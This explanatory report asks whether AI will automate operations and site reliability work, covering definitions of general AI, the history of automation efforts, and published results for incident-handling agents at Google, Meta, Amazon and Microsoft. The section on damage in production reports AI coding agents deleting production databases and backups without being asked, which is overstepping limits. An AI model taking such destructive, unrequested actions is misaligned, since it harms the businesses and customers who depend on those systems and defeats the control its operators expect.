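# Will general AI automate all operations work, and when?

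## What do operations work, general AI and full automation mean?

Operations work means deploying, monitoring, repairing and maintaining computer systems that people depend on. Banks, hospitals, airlines and online shops employ people to do it, or pay another company that does. Engineers have been writing software to automate parts of the job for more than two decades. AI agents, AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, now do some of it too. Researchers and forecasters disagree about when machines might do all of it, and all other desk work, partly because they define terms such as "general AI" differently. A system can count as general AI under one definition but not under another, and might still be unable to do an important part of an operations engineer's job.

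### One incident at an online shop

Suppose that at six on a Friday evening, an online shop releases a new version of its checkout software to production, the live systems that customers use. Because of a fault, the new version opens a connection to the database whenever a customer enters a discount code and never closes it. Nobody notices for twenty-five minutes, until the database reaches its connection limit and payments stop.

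A monitoring program that counts failed payments sends an alert to the phone of the engineer on call. The shop now has an incident, an unplanned fault or degradation in production that needs a response. In the *Introduction* to Google's book on running large services, Google vice president Ben Treynor Sloss reserves alerts for problems that a person must act on immediately. Problems that can wait a few days become tickets, and everything else goes into logs that nobody reads unless something else prompts them to.

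The engineer then diagnoses the problem. She sees that the failures start at the database, not at the card company, and that the number of connections has reached its limit. The fault is unfamiliar, so she has no playbook, a set of written instructions for dealing with it. Google found that repairs with a playbook take about a third as long as improvised ones. She looks for a recent change, since changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages in Google's experience, and the release log shows a new version at six o'clock. She doesn't need to know which line of code is wrong to put the old version back, and at 18:51 customers can pay again. Restoring the old version is an example of mitigation, an action that stops the harm of an incident whether or not it removes the cause.

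On Monday, a developer makes the permanent repair by finding the unclosed connection and correcting the code, then releases the new version to one customer in a hundred before everyone else. After the repair, the engineer writes a review, called a postmortem, recording what happened and why, and assigns work to stop it happening again. Google's practice is to look for faults to fix rather than someone to blame. Here the work might include adding an alert for when the database reaches 80% of its connection limit, which would have given warning before any payment failed.

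*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) follows a simulated outage through much the same stages, from the first alert to filing follow-up work, with an AI tool assisting the engineer throughout. An incident is convenient to demonstrate because it has a beginning, an end and a visible result, but people can easily mistake incident response for the whole of operations work.

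### DevOps, SRE and toil

Traditionally, developers wrote software and systems administrators ran it. Treynor Sloss describes a standing conflict between the two groups, because developers wanted to launch new features, administrators did not want anything to break while they were on call, and most outages began with a change. The administrators' team also had to grow as traffic grew. DevOps is the practice of having the same teams build and run software, and automating much of the release process. Site reliability engineering (SRE) treats operations as a software engineering problem with measured reliability targets. It began with a team of seven that Treynor Sloss took over at Google in 2003. Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps* describes DevOps as a broad set of principles and SRE as a job role that puts some of them into practice.

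SREs call the part of operations they most want to be rid of "toil". Google's *Eliminating Toil* defines it as work tied to running a live service that tends to be manual and repetitive, could be done by a machine, arrives as an interruption, leaves the service no better than before, and grows in step with the service. If the shop's engineer had to restart the database by hand every Friday, that would be toil, but finding the leaking connections for the first time and correcting the code would not. Google's *Identifying and tracking toil using SRE principles* (2020) gives everyday examples, such as handling requests for more quota, changing the structure of a database and pasting commands from a playbook. At the time of the book, Google's quarterly surveys of its SREs found that toil took up about 33% of their time on average, though some reported none and others 80%.

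Google's engineers warn in a footnote that work can need human judgement and still be toil. A badly designed service may send out several alerts a day that each take real judgement to answer, and answering them is toil until someone rebuilds the service. Operations work can therefore disappear either because a machine becomes able to do it or because a better design removes the need for it, and only the first is evidence about AI.

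### The work between incidents

Much of the job goes on when nothing has broken. The shop's engineers have to plan capacity, which means estimating well before December how many servers the Christmas trade will need. They forecast ordinary growth, add the jump that a sales campaign will bring, and run load tests to find out how many orders a server can take. They also manage the release process, including how many customers get a new version first, what counts as a sign of trouble, and how to restore the old version. And they advise on design. If developers are planning a loyalty scheme, the engineers should ask before it is built whether customers will still be able to pay when the loyalty database is down.

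Operations work also involves negotiation. Suppose the shop has promised to be available 99.9% of the time. A thirty-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the promise allows about 43 minutes of failure, which Google calls an error budget. Friday's outage used 26 of them. With 17 minutes left, the shop must decide whether to launch its loyalty scheme next week as planned, and marketing has already paid for the advertisements. At Google, a team that has used up its error budget may have its releases stopped for the rest of the quarter. Treynor Sloss admits that product developers may not accept this unless their managers insist. He also treats the choice of target as a product question, not a technical one, because it depends on what customers will put up with and where else they could shop.

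Finally, somebody has to install servers in racks, replace failed disks and find loose cables. If a company rents its computing from a cloud provider, the provider's technicians do this work. Of the operations work described so far, only this part is clearly not cognitive work, meaning paid work that a person can do entirely by handling information, without physical action. Operations work and cognitive work therefore overlap, but neither contains all of the other.

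### Three claims about automation

The most modest claim about AI and operations is that AI automates many DevOps tasks, such as sorting alerts, suggesting causes and rolling back a release. A much larger claim is that AI could do the whole operations job, including the Christmas forecast and the argument over the loyalty scheme. A still larger claim is that AI could do all cognitive work, including the shop's accounts, contracts and advertising.

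The field's vocabulary makes operations work, general AI and full automation easy to confuse. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI in operations, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues grade systems by autonomy. At the top of their scale, "full autonomy" means that a system manages an incident from end to end. A company could buy such a system and still need people to plan its capacity. They expect SREs to remain, designing the limits within which the agents act. In *What do we do, now that we're happy?*, a talk to a conference of reliability engineers, Murphy (2025) imagined an oracle that could do SRE as a general AI would, and used a slide to point out that this is different from incident response.

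If AI could do all cognitive work, it could do nearly all operations work, except physical tasks such as handling disks and cables. But being able to do operations work doesn't imply being able to do all cognitive work. An AI that kept every computer system in the world running might still be unable to draft a lease. Automating many separate tasks also doesn't automate a whole job, because part of the job is deciding which task to do next and noticing tasks that nobody wrote down.

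Each claim can also be about feasibility, meaning that machines could do the work, or about adoption, meaning that organisations let them do it. Suppose the shop's bank requires a named person to approve every change to the payment system. Even if an AI could make those changes faultlessly, the engineer would still have to be on call on Friday night to approve them.

### Definitions that experts answer

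General AI is AI that can do any cognitive task a person can do, at least as well. This definition is good enough for conversation but too vague for a forecast, because it doesn't specify which person the AI must match or at what price. People who ask experts when general AI will arrive use more precise wording.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as arriving "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same words, so answers from different years at least concern the same event.

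AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked other respondents a different question, about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that such machines could be built for every occupation. The instructions for both HLMI and FAOL were to ignore ways in which being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

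The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes AGI as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which sets a higher standard of skill and leaves out cost. The institute uses the first definition for its headline figures.

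| | Unit | Physical work | Cost | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Included, since the wording makes no exception | Lower than human workers | Feasibility |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Included, since the wording makes no exception | Lower than human workers | Feasibility |
| The panel's AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Up to five times human labour | The system must be on the market, but employers need not use it |

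*A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures a system against the range of mental abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, rather than against jobs or prices. If a system did well on this measure, the shop's owner might still not know whether it could run the checkout, or how much that would cost.

Suppose the shop could buy a product that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nine tasks in ten in every desk occupation, at three times the cost of a person. It would be AGI by the panel's definition but not HLMI, because it costs more than the people it would replace and cannot change a disk. Cost alone would be a sensible reason for the owner to keep the engineer.

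Because the threshold is 90%, AGI in the panel's sense could also exist before AI can do the whole operations job. If the engineer's job consists of twenty tasks, the product could fail at two and still qualify. This would hardly matter to the shop if the two were filling in time sheets and tidying old documents, but if they were diagnosing new kinds of faults and judging whether to freeze releases before Christmas, the shop would still need an engineer on call every night of the year.

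The panel's definition requires one system that is good at every desk job, but neither HLMI nor FAOL requires a single general machine. One specialised system might run the shop's servers while a robot looked after the racks, though neither could do the other's work. With a specialised machine for every occupation, full automation of labor would be feasible without general AI.

It is much harder to think of machines that would meet HLMI but fail FAOL. If machines can do every task, including deciding what to do next, they can presumably do the jobs made up of those tasks, and Grace and colleagues reason similarly. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest, among other explanations, that some respondents thought of physical work only when asked about occupations,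 or considered adoption rather than feasibility despite the instruction. In the shop, "find the fault" brings to mind a program reading logs, while "operations engineer" brings to mind a person who carries a pager and a key to the server room, and whose employer would have to decide to let her go.

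## Why did earlier automation not remove the operators?

Engineers were trying to make machines run without people long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why these attempts tended to leave the operators with a harder job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits, but the online shop's engineer would recognise most of what she described.

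### The hardest work, without the practice

Designers who think operators are slow and unreliable automate everything they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may be a novice again, and that when the plant swings he cannot easily tell whether the plant or his own handling is at fault. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 minutes or more before their shift to get that feel. Because he is called only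 when something has gone wrong, he needs above-average skill despite being out of practice.

Monitoring an automated plant is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to make those decisions faster and better than he does. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if his judgement was not good enough to run the plant, it is unclear why anyone should rely on it to check the computer.

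Suppose the online shop buys software that detects failed payments and automatically restores the previous version. It resolves forty-five of the next fifty incidents without calling the engineer. Restoring the old version doesn't fix the other five, so she has to handle them without the practice the forty-five would have given her. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training. Simulators help, but trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

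### IBM's self-managing computers

In October 2001 IBM proposed automating most of this work in *Autonomic Computing*, a manifesto by its head of research, Paul Horn. Horn was responding to a shortage of IT workers. By some estimates, connecting a billion people and millions of businesses to the internet would take more than 200 million of them. He wanted computers to run themselves, as the autonomic nervous system regulates the heart without conscious effort. In one of his examples, a future computing supplier has automated over 95% of its systems administration, and its administrators handle only exceptional problems.

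*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), by two IBM researchers, then sketched how such a computer might work. Each part of a system, such as a server or a database, would have a manager program. The manager would monitor the part and its surroundings, analyse the readings, plan a response and execute the plan, drawing on a shared store of knowledge, and then start again. On the shop's bad Friday, the database's manager would have counted the open connections, predicted that they would soon reach the limit, planned to close the idle ones, and closed them. It would have had to keep closing connections all evening, because the fault in the checkout code would have remained.

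In Kephart and Chess's own example, an upgrade adds five modules to an accounting system. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program reads the logs, uses a map of the connections to work out which module caused the problem, and sends a ticket to a human developer, who corrects the code.

People would therefore still repair new faults and set the system's goals. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce the number of human errors, but warned that they would magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. For example, if the shop's owner asked for the fastest possible checkout at the lowest cost and forgot to mention fraud checks, the system might switch those checks off on every server at once.

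Some of the technology already existed in 2001, such as storage that recovers data after a disk fails and mainframes that worked 99.999% of the time. Running a whole network of different computers this way was harder, and IBM admitted that nobody yet knew how to optimise all the layers together. Enterprise Management Associates' *Practical Autonomic Computing* (2006) still put labour at about 70% of IT budgets. But IBM, which was selling autonomic computing, commissioned the study behind that figure, and the figure covers all IT labour, not just operations.

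### NoOps

Cloud computing also offered companies a way to rely on a provider's operators instead of their own. Forrester's *I Don’t Want DevOps. I Want NoOps* (2011), a blog post from a technology research firm, promised software developers that they would never have to speak to an operations professional again, because they would get servers and tools for releasing software from the cloud when they needed them. Under this plan, operations staff would still run the infrastructure and supply the tools. According to InfoQ's *NoOps* (2012), Forrester's fuller report conceded that "there is no magic" and predicted that operations professionals would still be needed but would work differently.

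Lucas Carlson, founder of the cloud company AppFog, made a bolder forecast. He estimated that developers spent 40% of their time on operations and predicted that this would fall to 5% in 2013 at start-ups using services like his. The rest of the work would move to the cloud provider. As InfoQ pointed out, cloud companies employ huge numbers of operations specialists, so much of what looked like automation to a start-up was work that had moved to those companies' staff.

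Netflix had better evidence. *Ops, DevOps and PaaS (NoOps) at Netflix* (Cockcroft, 2012) described the company's move from roughly a thousand systems in its own data centres to roughly ten thousand virtual servers rented from Amazon. Before the move, developers spent hours a week in meetings with operations staff, and releases went out every two weeks. In the cloud, a developer could start new code alongside the old, send traffic to one server as a trial, and then switch everything over, or back again within seconds. Most of the old operations staff left over three years, and a smaller team replaced them.

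But Netflix's developers now took turns on call for the code they had written. A reliability team, which was still hiring, coordinated the response to major outages, and three engineers looked after about 600 database servers. John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, thought NoOps was a new name for his own job. Allspaw (2012) replied that an engineer who releases a change, watches the measurements and decides whether to continue is doing operations, regardless of her title or boss. He also doubted that Netflix was fast because it had no operations department. Etsy had one, and had made 25 changes to its live website the day before he wrote.

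Cockcroft had a point too. One engineer for every 200 database servers implies a great deal of automation, and the hours of meetings did disappear. But he did not count the developers' nights on call or the work of Amazon's staff, so we cannot tell from his account how much labour NoOps saved overall. People also have to maintain the software that NoOps depends on. In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Underwood (2015) noted that the idea assumes a programmable operating system for whole clusters of machines "that works".

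### Google's limit on toil, and AIOps

Google, which had a more modest aim, limits operational work to 50% of its SRE teams' time so that they can spend the rest on engineering. It has automated much of the release process, but its engineers still name interruptions and urgent alerts as their largest sources of toil. Google calculates that each engineer on a six-person rota spends at least two weeks in every six, a third of their time, on on-call shifts and interruptions. In a team of eight, the minimum is a quarter. Either way, the rota takes the equivalent of two full-time people, and better tools will free that time only if they are good enough for the company to abolish the rota.

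AIOps is the industry's name for monitoring software that uses machine learning. It learns the usual pattern of a system's measurements, flags departures from it, and groups alerts that probably have the same cause. Kephart and Chess had called for something similar in 2003: statistical models that could predict performance problems from streams of readings. Vendors promised much more. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, told customers that they could automate their IT operations "up to 100%", though that wording guaranteed no minimum. AIOps mainly automated the detection of faults and part of the diagnosis, while engineers still decided what to do and did it. Adoption was also incomplete, at least at first. Catchpoint's *2021 SRE Report* (2021), a survey by another monitoring company, concluded that AI was exciting but that companies had not fully adopted it.

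### How automation makes more work

The total work of running computer systems is the number of systems multiplied by the hours each one takes. Suppose an online shop has ten services and each needs ten hours of attention a week, for a total of a hundred hours. Automation cuts this to two hours each, and the total falls to twenty. Because each service now takes so little work, the shop adds services for reviews and recommendations, and versions of everything for other countries. By the time it has fifty services, the total is a hundred hours again. The services also depend on one another. Ten services can form 45 pairs, but fifty can form 1,225, and any pair that exchanges data can fail in a way that neither service would alone.

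IBM expected this growth. In its manifesto, it called complexity an unavoidable by-product of automation and predicted that if computing became simpler to use, more people would use it, in ways nobody could foresee. Ganek and Corbi (2003) observed in IBM's own journal that increasingly valuable and complex systems already required more and more skilled people. At Netflix, the cloud made it easy to add servers, and the company soon had ten times as many as it had run in its data centres.

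The new systems failed in new ways. Cockcroft's blog lists cloud outages, including one that hit Microsoft's cloud worldwide on 29 February 2012 because of the leap year, and another a year later because a security certificate had expired. A business with its own server can make the same mistakes, but they don't stop everyone else's work.

Figures on whether operators' work has shrunk are poor. The longest series comes from Catchpoint, which asks engineers every year how much of their work is toil. The reported share fell gradually from 2020 to 2024 and then rose in 2025, according to its *SRE Report 2026* (2026). One explanation, which Catchpoint took from Google's DORA research programme, is that teams fill the time AI frees up with more operational work. That would fit the shop's arithmetic, but the answers are engineers' own estimates. When reported toil fell by 15% in a year, Catchpoint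 wondered whether the pandemic was responsible, and only 22% of the 300 respondents claimed to measure toil scientifically, as *Survey Reveals Slight Decline in Level of SRE Toil* noted. Catchpoint's *SRE Report 2023* (2023) acknowledged that people confuse the technical term with the ordinary English word. Google's own toil surveys also rely on self-reporting.

Even perfect answers would not show how many operators there are. If a company doubles its engineers while toil falls from 40% to 30% of their time, total hours of toil rise by half. None of these sources counts operators across the industry from year to year, so the claim that growth has offset the savings from automation is plausible but unproven.

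Growth in demand does not always cancel the labour savings from automation. A chart in the IBM manifesto shows that the labour needed to grow 100 bushels of wheat in America fell from 300 hours to 3 over nearly two centuries. Farming's share of the labour force fell from 90% to 2.6%, because demand for food did not keep up with productivity. Demand for software has so far been much harder to satisfy.

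### Does it follow that people will always be needed?

Some people in the industry think operators will never disappear. For example, a contributor to Deloitte's *DevOps, NoOps* wrote that the disappearance of operations engineers "will never happen". That conclusion is easy to draw, because people have repeatedly predicted the end of operators over forty years and operators still have jobs.

But the operators stayed largely because the machines of the day could not do some of the work. The plant operator got the tasks that the designer could not automate, and the developer got the bugs that matched no known repair. General AI could, by definition, do any of this work that was cognitive, without anyone specifying each task in advance. It could also do the extra work that growth creates. The shop's fifty services would still need a hundred hours of attention a week, but the AI could provide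 all of it.

Earlier failures are weak evidence about general AI because nobody had it to try. Kephart and Chess explicitly hoped to achieve autonomic computing without "fully solving the AI problem". Autonomic computing, NoOps and AIOps also faced the same obstacle, so they should not count as three independent failures.

Bainbridge wrote that there would always be substantial human involvement, but her reasons don't depend on what machines can do. Automating a rare task may cost more than it is worth, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no person in it. General AI would weaken the first reason because engineers would no longer have to design special machinery for each rare task, though running the AI would still cost money. Better machines might not change whether the public accepts such a system. Kephart and Chess's point about goals also still holds in part. An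 AI could draft the shop's policies and ask about the fraud checks, but it would still need to know what the owner wanted. The shop would therefore still need an owner, but this wouldn't be a reason to keep a night rota.

The ironies apply to any AI that can't do the whole job. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts, extends them to the people who now supervise AI agents in office work. The problem may be worst shortly before full automation, when a system handles ninety-nine incidents in a hundred and the engineer has almost no practice for the last one. If the AI then became better than her at every decision, she could not check its decisions as it made them. The bank might still insist on having her name on the rota, but it should not assume that this makes its operations much safer.

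## How much operations work do AI agents do today?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all described AI agents that work on their own live systems, but none claims that its agents handle 99% of incidents. The agents do much of the investigating but make fewer of the repairs. They often need a person's approval before making a repair, though Google and Microsoft let them act alone in some cases. The companies mostly report how many incidents the agents handle and how much time they save. They don't report what share of all operations work agents have taken over, so we largely have to infer it.

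### Google's autonomy levels

In their paper on AI at Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide incident handling into five functions and grade a system by which ones run without a person. The functions are monitoring the service, investigating a fault, approving a response, actuating it (making the change), and self-direction, which means working through several steps when one action is not enough.

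| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Actuation | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

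The paper's text describes L0 as entirely manual, but its table assigns monitoring to software even at that level. By the table's definition, the online shop was at L0 on the Friday its payments stopped, because a program noticed the failed payments and the engineer did everything else.

At L1, an agent would have told her that the new checkout version was the likely cause, and she would have restored the old version herself. At L2, the agent would have prepared to restore the old version and done so once she approved. At L3, it would have restored the old version without asking, and might have notified her. L3 applies only to well-defined situations, and people still handle new kinds of incidents that need several steps. At L4, if restoring the old version had not helped, the agent would have tried other fixes until payments worked.

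Each step up needs more evidence. L1 mostly requires that the tools exist and that engineers use them. L2 requires confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way for it to make changes. Google treats the step to L3 as critical because nobody reviews a change before the agent makes it. So the agent must first do consistently well on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right answer.

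### AI Operator, from alert to escalation

Google built an agent called AI Operator to respond first when an alert arrives. If the shop had used it, the alert for failed payments would have started several investigations at once, which might have covered the database's logs, recent releases and the programs that the checkout depends on. The agent uses records of how engineers investigated similar incidents to help it form and test explanations. It shows its reasoning on a screen, where the engineer can comment or direct it elsewhere.

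After identifying the new version as the cause, AI Operator would have chosen to restore the old one. It can't make the change directly, so it sends a request to a separate control program, which does a dry run of the change, confirms that it concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions under way. In a minor incident, the change can then go ahead without human approval, though the control program can require approval if it detects unusual risk. For critical operations, an engineer has to approve the change first, and a shop that can't take payments would presumably count as critical. Engineers also have an emergency control that pauses all the agents' changes.

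AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation. Trying a second mitigation is one of the abilities that define L4, but Google rates the agent at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. When it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its safe limits, the agent calls a person and posts its whole investigation so they can continue it. The shop would still have lost the minutes the agent spent.

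Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how many it resolved or how many of those were minor. They count a proposed mitigation as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone does not count. They illustrate the marking with one success and one failure, which is not enough to work out a success rate.

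### What Google has measured

The published measurements cover tools that help engineers investigate incidents, not AI Operator. Google measures mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop the harm from an incident.

Google's Incident Hypothesis tool gives the engineer one likely cause and suggests how to check it. Google ran an A/B test, which compares cases with and without a tool, and found that the hypotheses cut mean time to mitigate by 10%. Investigation Dashboards gather the graphs, past incidents and instructions relevant to an alert, and run automatic checks written by product teams. Google reports a cut of roughly 44% for the incidents the dashboards support, but mentions no A/B test. In the shop's 26-minute outage, a 10% cut would have saved less than three minutes, and a 44% cut more than eleven.

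The 44% figure is less reliable. If Google compared supported incidents with unsupported ones, part of the difference may be because teams write checks for familiar faults, which are quicker to deal with anyway. If it compared supported incidents with earlier ones, other improvements may have contributed. Both figures come from Google, which gave no sample sizes and sells the Gemini models its tools run on.

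Agents at Google also do some of the work around an incident. A blog post that accompanies the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues lists agents that summarise discussions, write handover notes, draft postmortems and keep playbooks up to date. It gives no figures for how much time this saves. Its examples do not include forecasting the Christmas trade or deciding whether to launch a loyalty scheme when the error budget is nearly gone. According to the post, there is also no need to replace older automation that already works, so agents do only part of the automated work at Google.

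### Agents that only investigate

Meta has published the most informative results. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents in the systems that rank and recommend content. The agent is at L1 on Google's scale, because it has no authority to change anything and engineers decide what to do with its findings. It has helped investigate several thousand incidents.

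Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta could score, and gave a useful direction in 60%. For the shop, "the checkout is using up the database's connections" might count as a useful direction, while the exact cause would be the discount-code feature that never closes them. An AI judge compared Diviner's findings with the causes that engineers had confirmed, and two experts independently scored a sample to check the judge. Diviner found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure and network incidents but only 25% of those involving experiment rollouts, where it often lacked the records it needed.

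In groups whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for Diviner, incidents in which engineers used it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. In groups without such procedures, the reduction was between zero and 10%. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on engineers first writing down what they know in a form the agent can use. These comparisons are observational, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that staffing, monitoring and the mix of incidents may also have differed.

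Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. Ending an incident hours sooner may not save anyone hours of work, for example if people would have spent most of that time waiting for the right expert. The 15% is therefore a better guide than the 52% to how much labour agents replace.

Amazon's figures show a similar gap. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) covers the general release of an agent sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In a customer testimonial from Amazon's own advertising business, AWS reports that investigation time fell by 58% across nine teams, but mean time to resolution fell by only 33%. On average, 86% of tickets received an automatic analysis of the cause, though this figure doesn't measure whether the analyses were correct. The teams had only begun experimenting with other agents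 that deploy fixes, so their established use is L1.

*OpsAgent* (2025) reports that Lenovo's agent diagnosed 10,492 production incidents over 53 days with an accuracy of about 84%. That is nearly twice the figure for Meta's agent, but the two agents diagnosed different incidents and were marked differently, so it doesn't show that Lenovo's is nearly twice as good. Lenovo's agent is also at L1, since it only diagnoses.

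### Agents that make repairs

Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, which can change live systems. *Run Modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and reports what it did. These correspond to L2 and L3. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems, and elsewhere in its documentation it advises customers to start in Review mode and switch to Autonomous once they trust the agent with a particular pattern. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog, the version built into one of its web portals can't change anything.

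Microsoft's claims about results are harder to assess. AbdulAziz (2026) reports in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously inside Microsoft over nine months and saved more than 50,000 developer hours. That is the time about 32 people would work in nine months at forty hours a week, which is modest for a company that runs thousands of services. A month earlier, Microsoft had announced a saving of more than 20,000 hours every month, which would be more than 180,000 over nine months. Both figures could be true if most of the saving came at the end of the period, but AbdulAziz doesn't explain how the hours were estimated.

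AbdulAziz also reported that one product group had cut its average time to mitigation from 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes with an agent. This 810-fold difference probably arises because the two numbers describe different incidents, with the agent resolving simple ones in minutes and a few very long ones raising the human average.

By August, the total had grown to more than 1.5 million incidents processed, "with up to 50% resolved autonomously without human intervention", according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). This was an advertisement for a trial offer, and 50% is a maximum, so the average could be far lower.

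Malik (2026), an engineer in Microsoft's cloud networking group, makes the boldest claim. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* reports that a group of cooperating agents resolved over 90% of incidents without people when the type of failure was well understood. That is L3 on Google's scale. But Malik did not publish the number of incidents or say how many were of a well-understood type. The agents pass unfamiliar failures to engineers, so if three in ten incidents were of a well-understood type, the agents would have resolved about 27% of the total. Agents also struggle in tests where faults keep arriving and overlapping. The best score on the benchmark in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) was 41.3 out of 100.

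Malik uses his own autonomy scale, also numbered from 0 to 4. His Level 2 agent acts alone and a person reviews its work afterwards, whereas Google's L2 agent needs permission first. A buyer who compared products by level number could end up with one that changes production systems without approval.

### Particle accelerators

Operators of particle accelerators, machines that drive beams of particles for research and medicine, have a comparable job. They start the machine, tune it, keep the beam stable and recover from faults. Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues (2026), in *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community*, adapted the automation levels used for self-driving cars. In September 2025, they asked staff at accelerator laboratories to grade their own machines on this scale and received 29 complete responses.

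The scale runs from Level 0, where operators set every current and voltage by hand, to Level 5, where routine operation needs no operator. At Level 3, the accelerator keeps itself stable until someone changes its goals or conditions. At Level 4, it also carries out all major procedures, such as setup and fine-tuning, while operators start and supervise them.

About a third of the accelerators were at Level 1, which offers operators assistance but no real automation. Only the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was at Level 4. Respondents expected nearly 60% of the machines to reach at least Level 3 after approved and planned upgrades, and almost 60% to be at Level 4 in about ten years. About one in ten expected their accelerator to still have no real automation by then, and nobody expected Level 5.

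These grades are rough. Two people independently graded each of two accelerators, and they disagreed by one level in four of six comparisons. Reimann and colleagues also thought the forecasts were optimistic. When asked what would drive the next step, 62% of respondents named algorithms that tune the machine automatically and 45% named programs that run fixed sequences of steps. Large language models, the kind of AI behind the agents at Google and Meta, were a marginal topic, so we can learn little from these forecasts about what such agents could do in a control room.

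Even Level 5 excludes physical repair. If a power supply burns out, a Level 5 accelerator only has to reach a safe state and alert the right expert. It can restart by itself after the repair. A fully automated accelerator could therefore still need technicians on site every night. Google's levels have a similar limit, since somebody still has to replace a broken server.

### Damage in production

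On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Car rental businesses use its software for reservations, payments and customer records. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

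Accounts of the recovery differ. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that PocketOS restored a partial backup with significant gaps, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Crane contacted lawyers and publicly called for stricter controls. He argued that written instructions only advise an AI, so the infrastructure must prevent destructive actions. Most of what is known about the case comes from Crane, and IBTimes UK noted that others would not rule out user error.

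Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task, ran into a problem and chose deletion as the solution. In Google's terms it acted at L3, but PocketOS had never tested it for that level. It could act alone simply because it had the access. To address this danger, Google's rules require that agents have their own identities and only the permissions they need, and that no tool be able to take down production on its own, whether a person or an agent is using it.

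A similar accident followed in July. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that an agent running a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production system for a test copy and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov, too, blamed the unrestricted access the developer had given the agent.

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 such accidents, in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against this kind of loss. To calculate an accident rate, we would also need to know how many changes agents made safely over the same period. To judge whether that rate was bad, we would need to know how often engineers with the same access delete databases by mistake.

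## How well do agents repair broken systems in tests?

Companies rarely publish how often their agents fail, so researchers build computer systems, break them and test whether agents can repair them. The best agents now pass about six in ten difficult tests of this kind. But database administrators did far better than agents on the same faults, and agents repaired almost nothing when new faults kept arriving.

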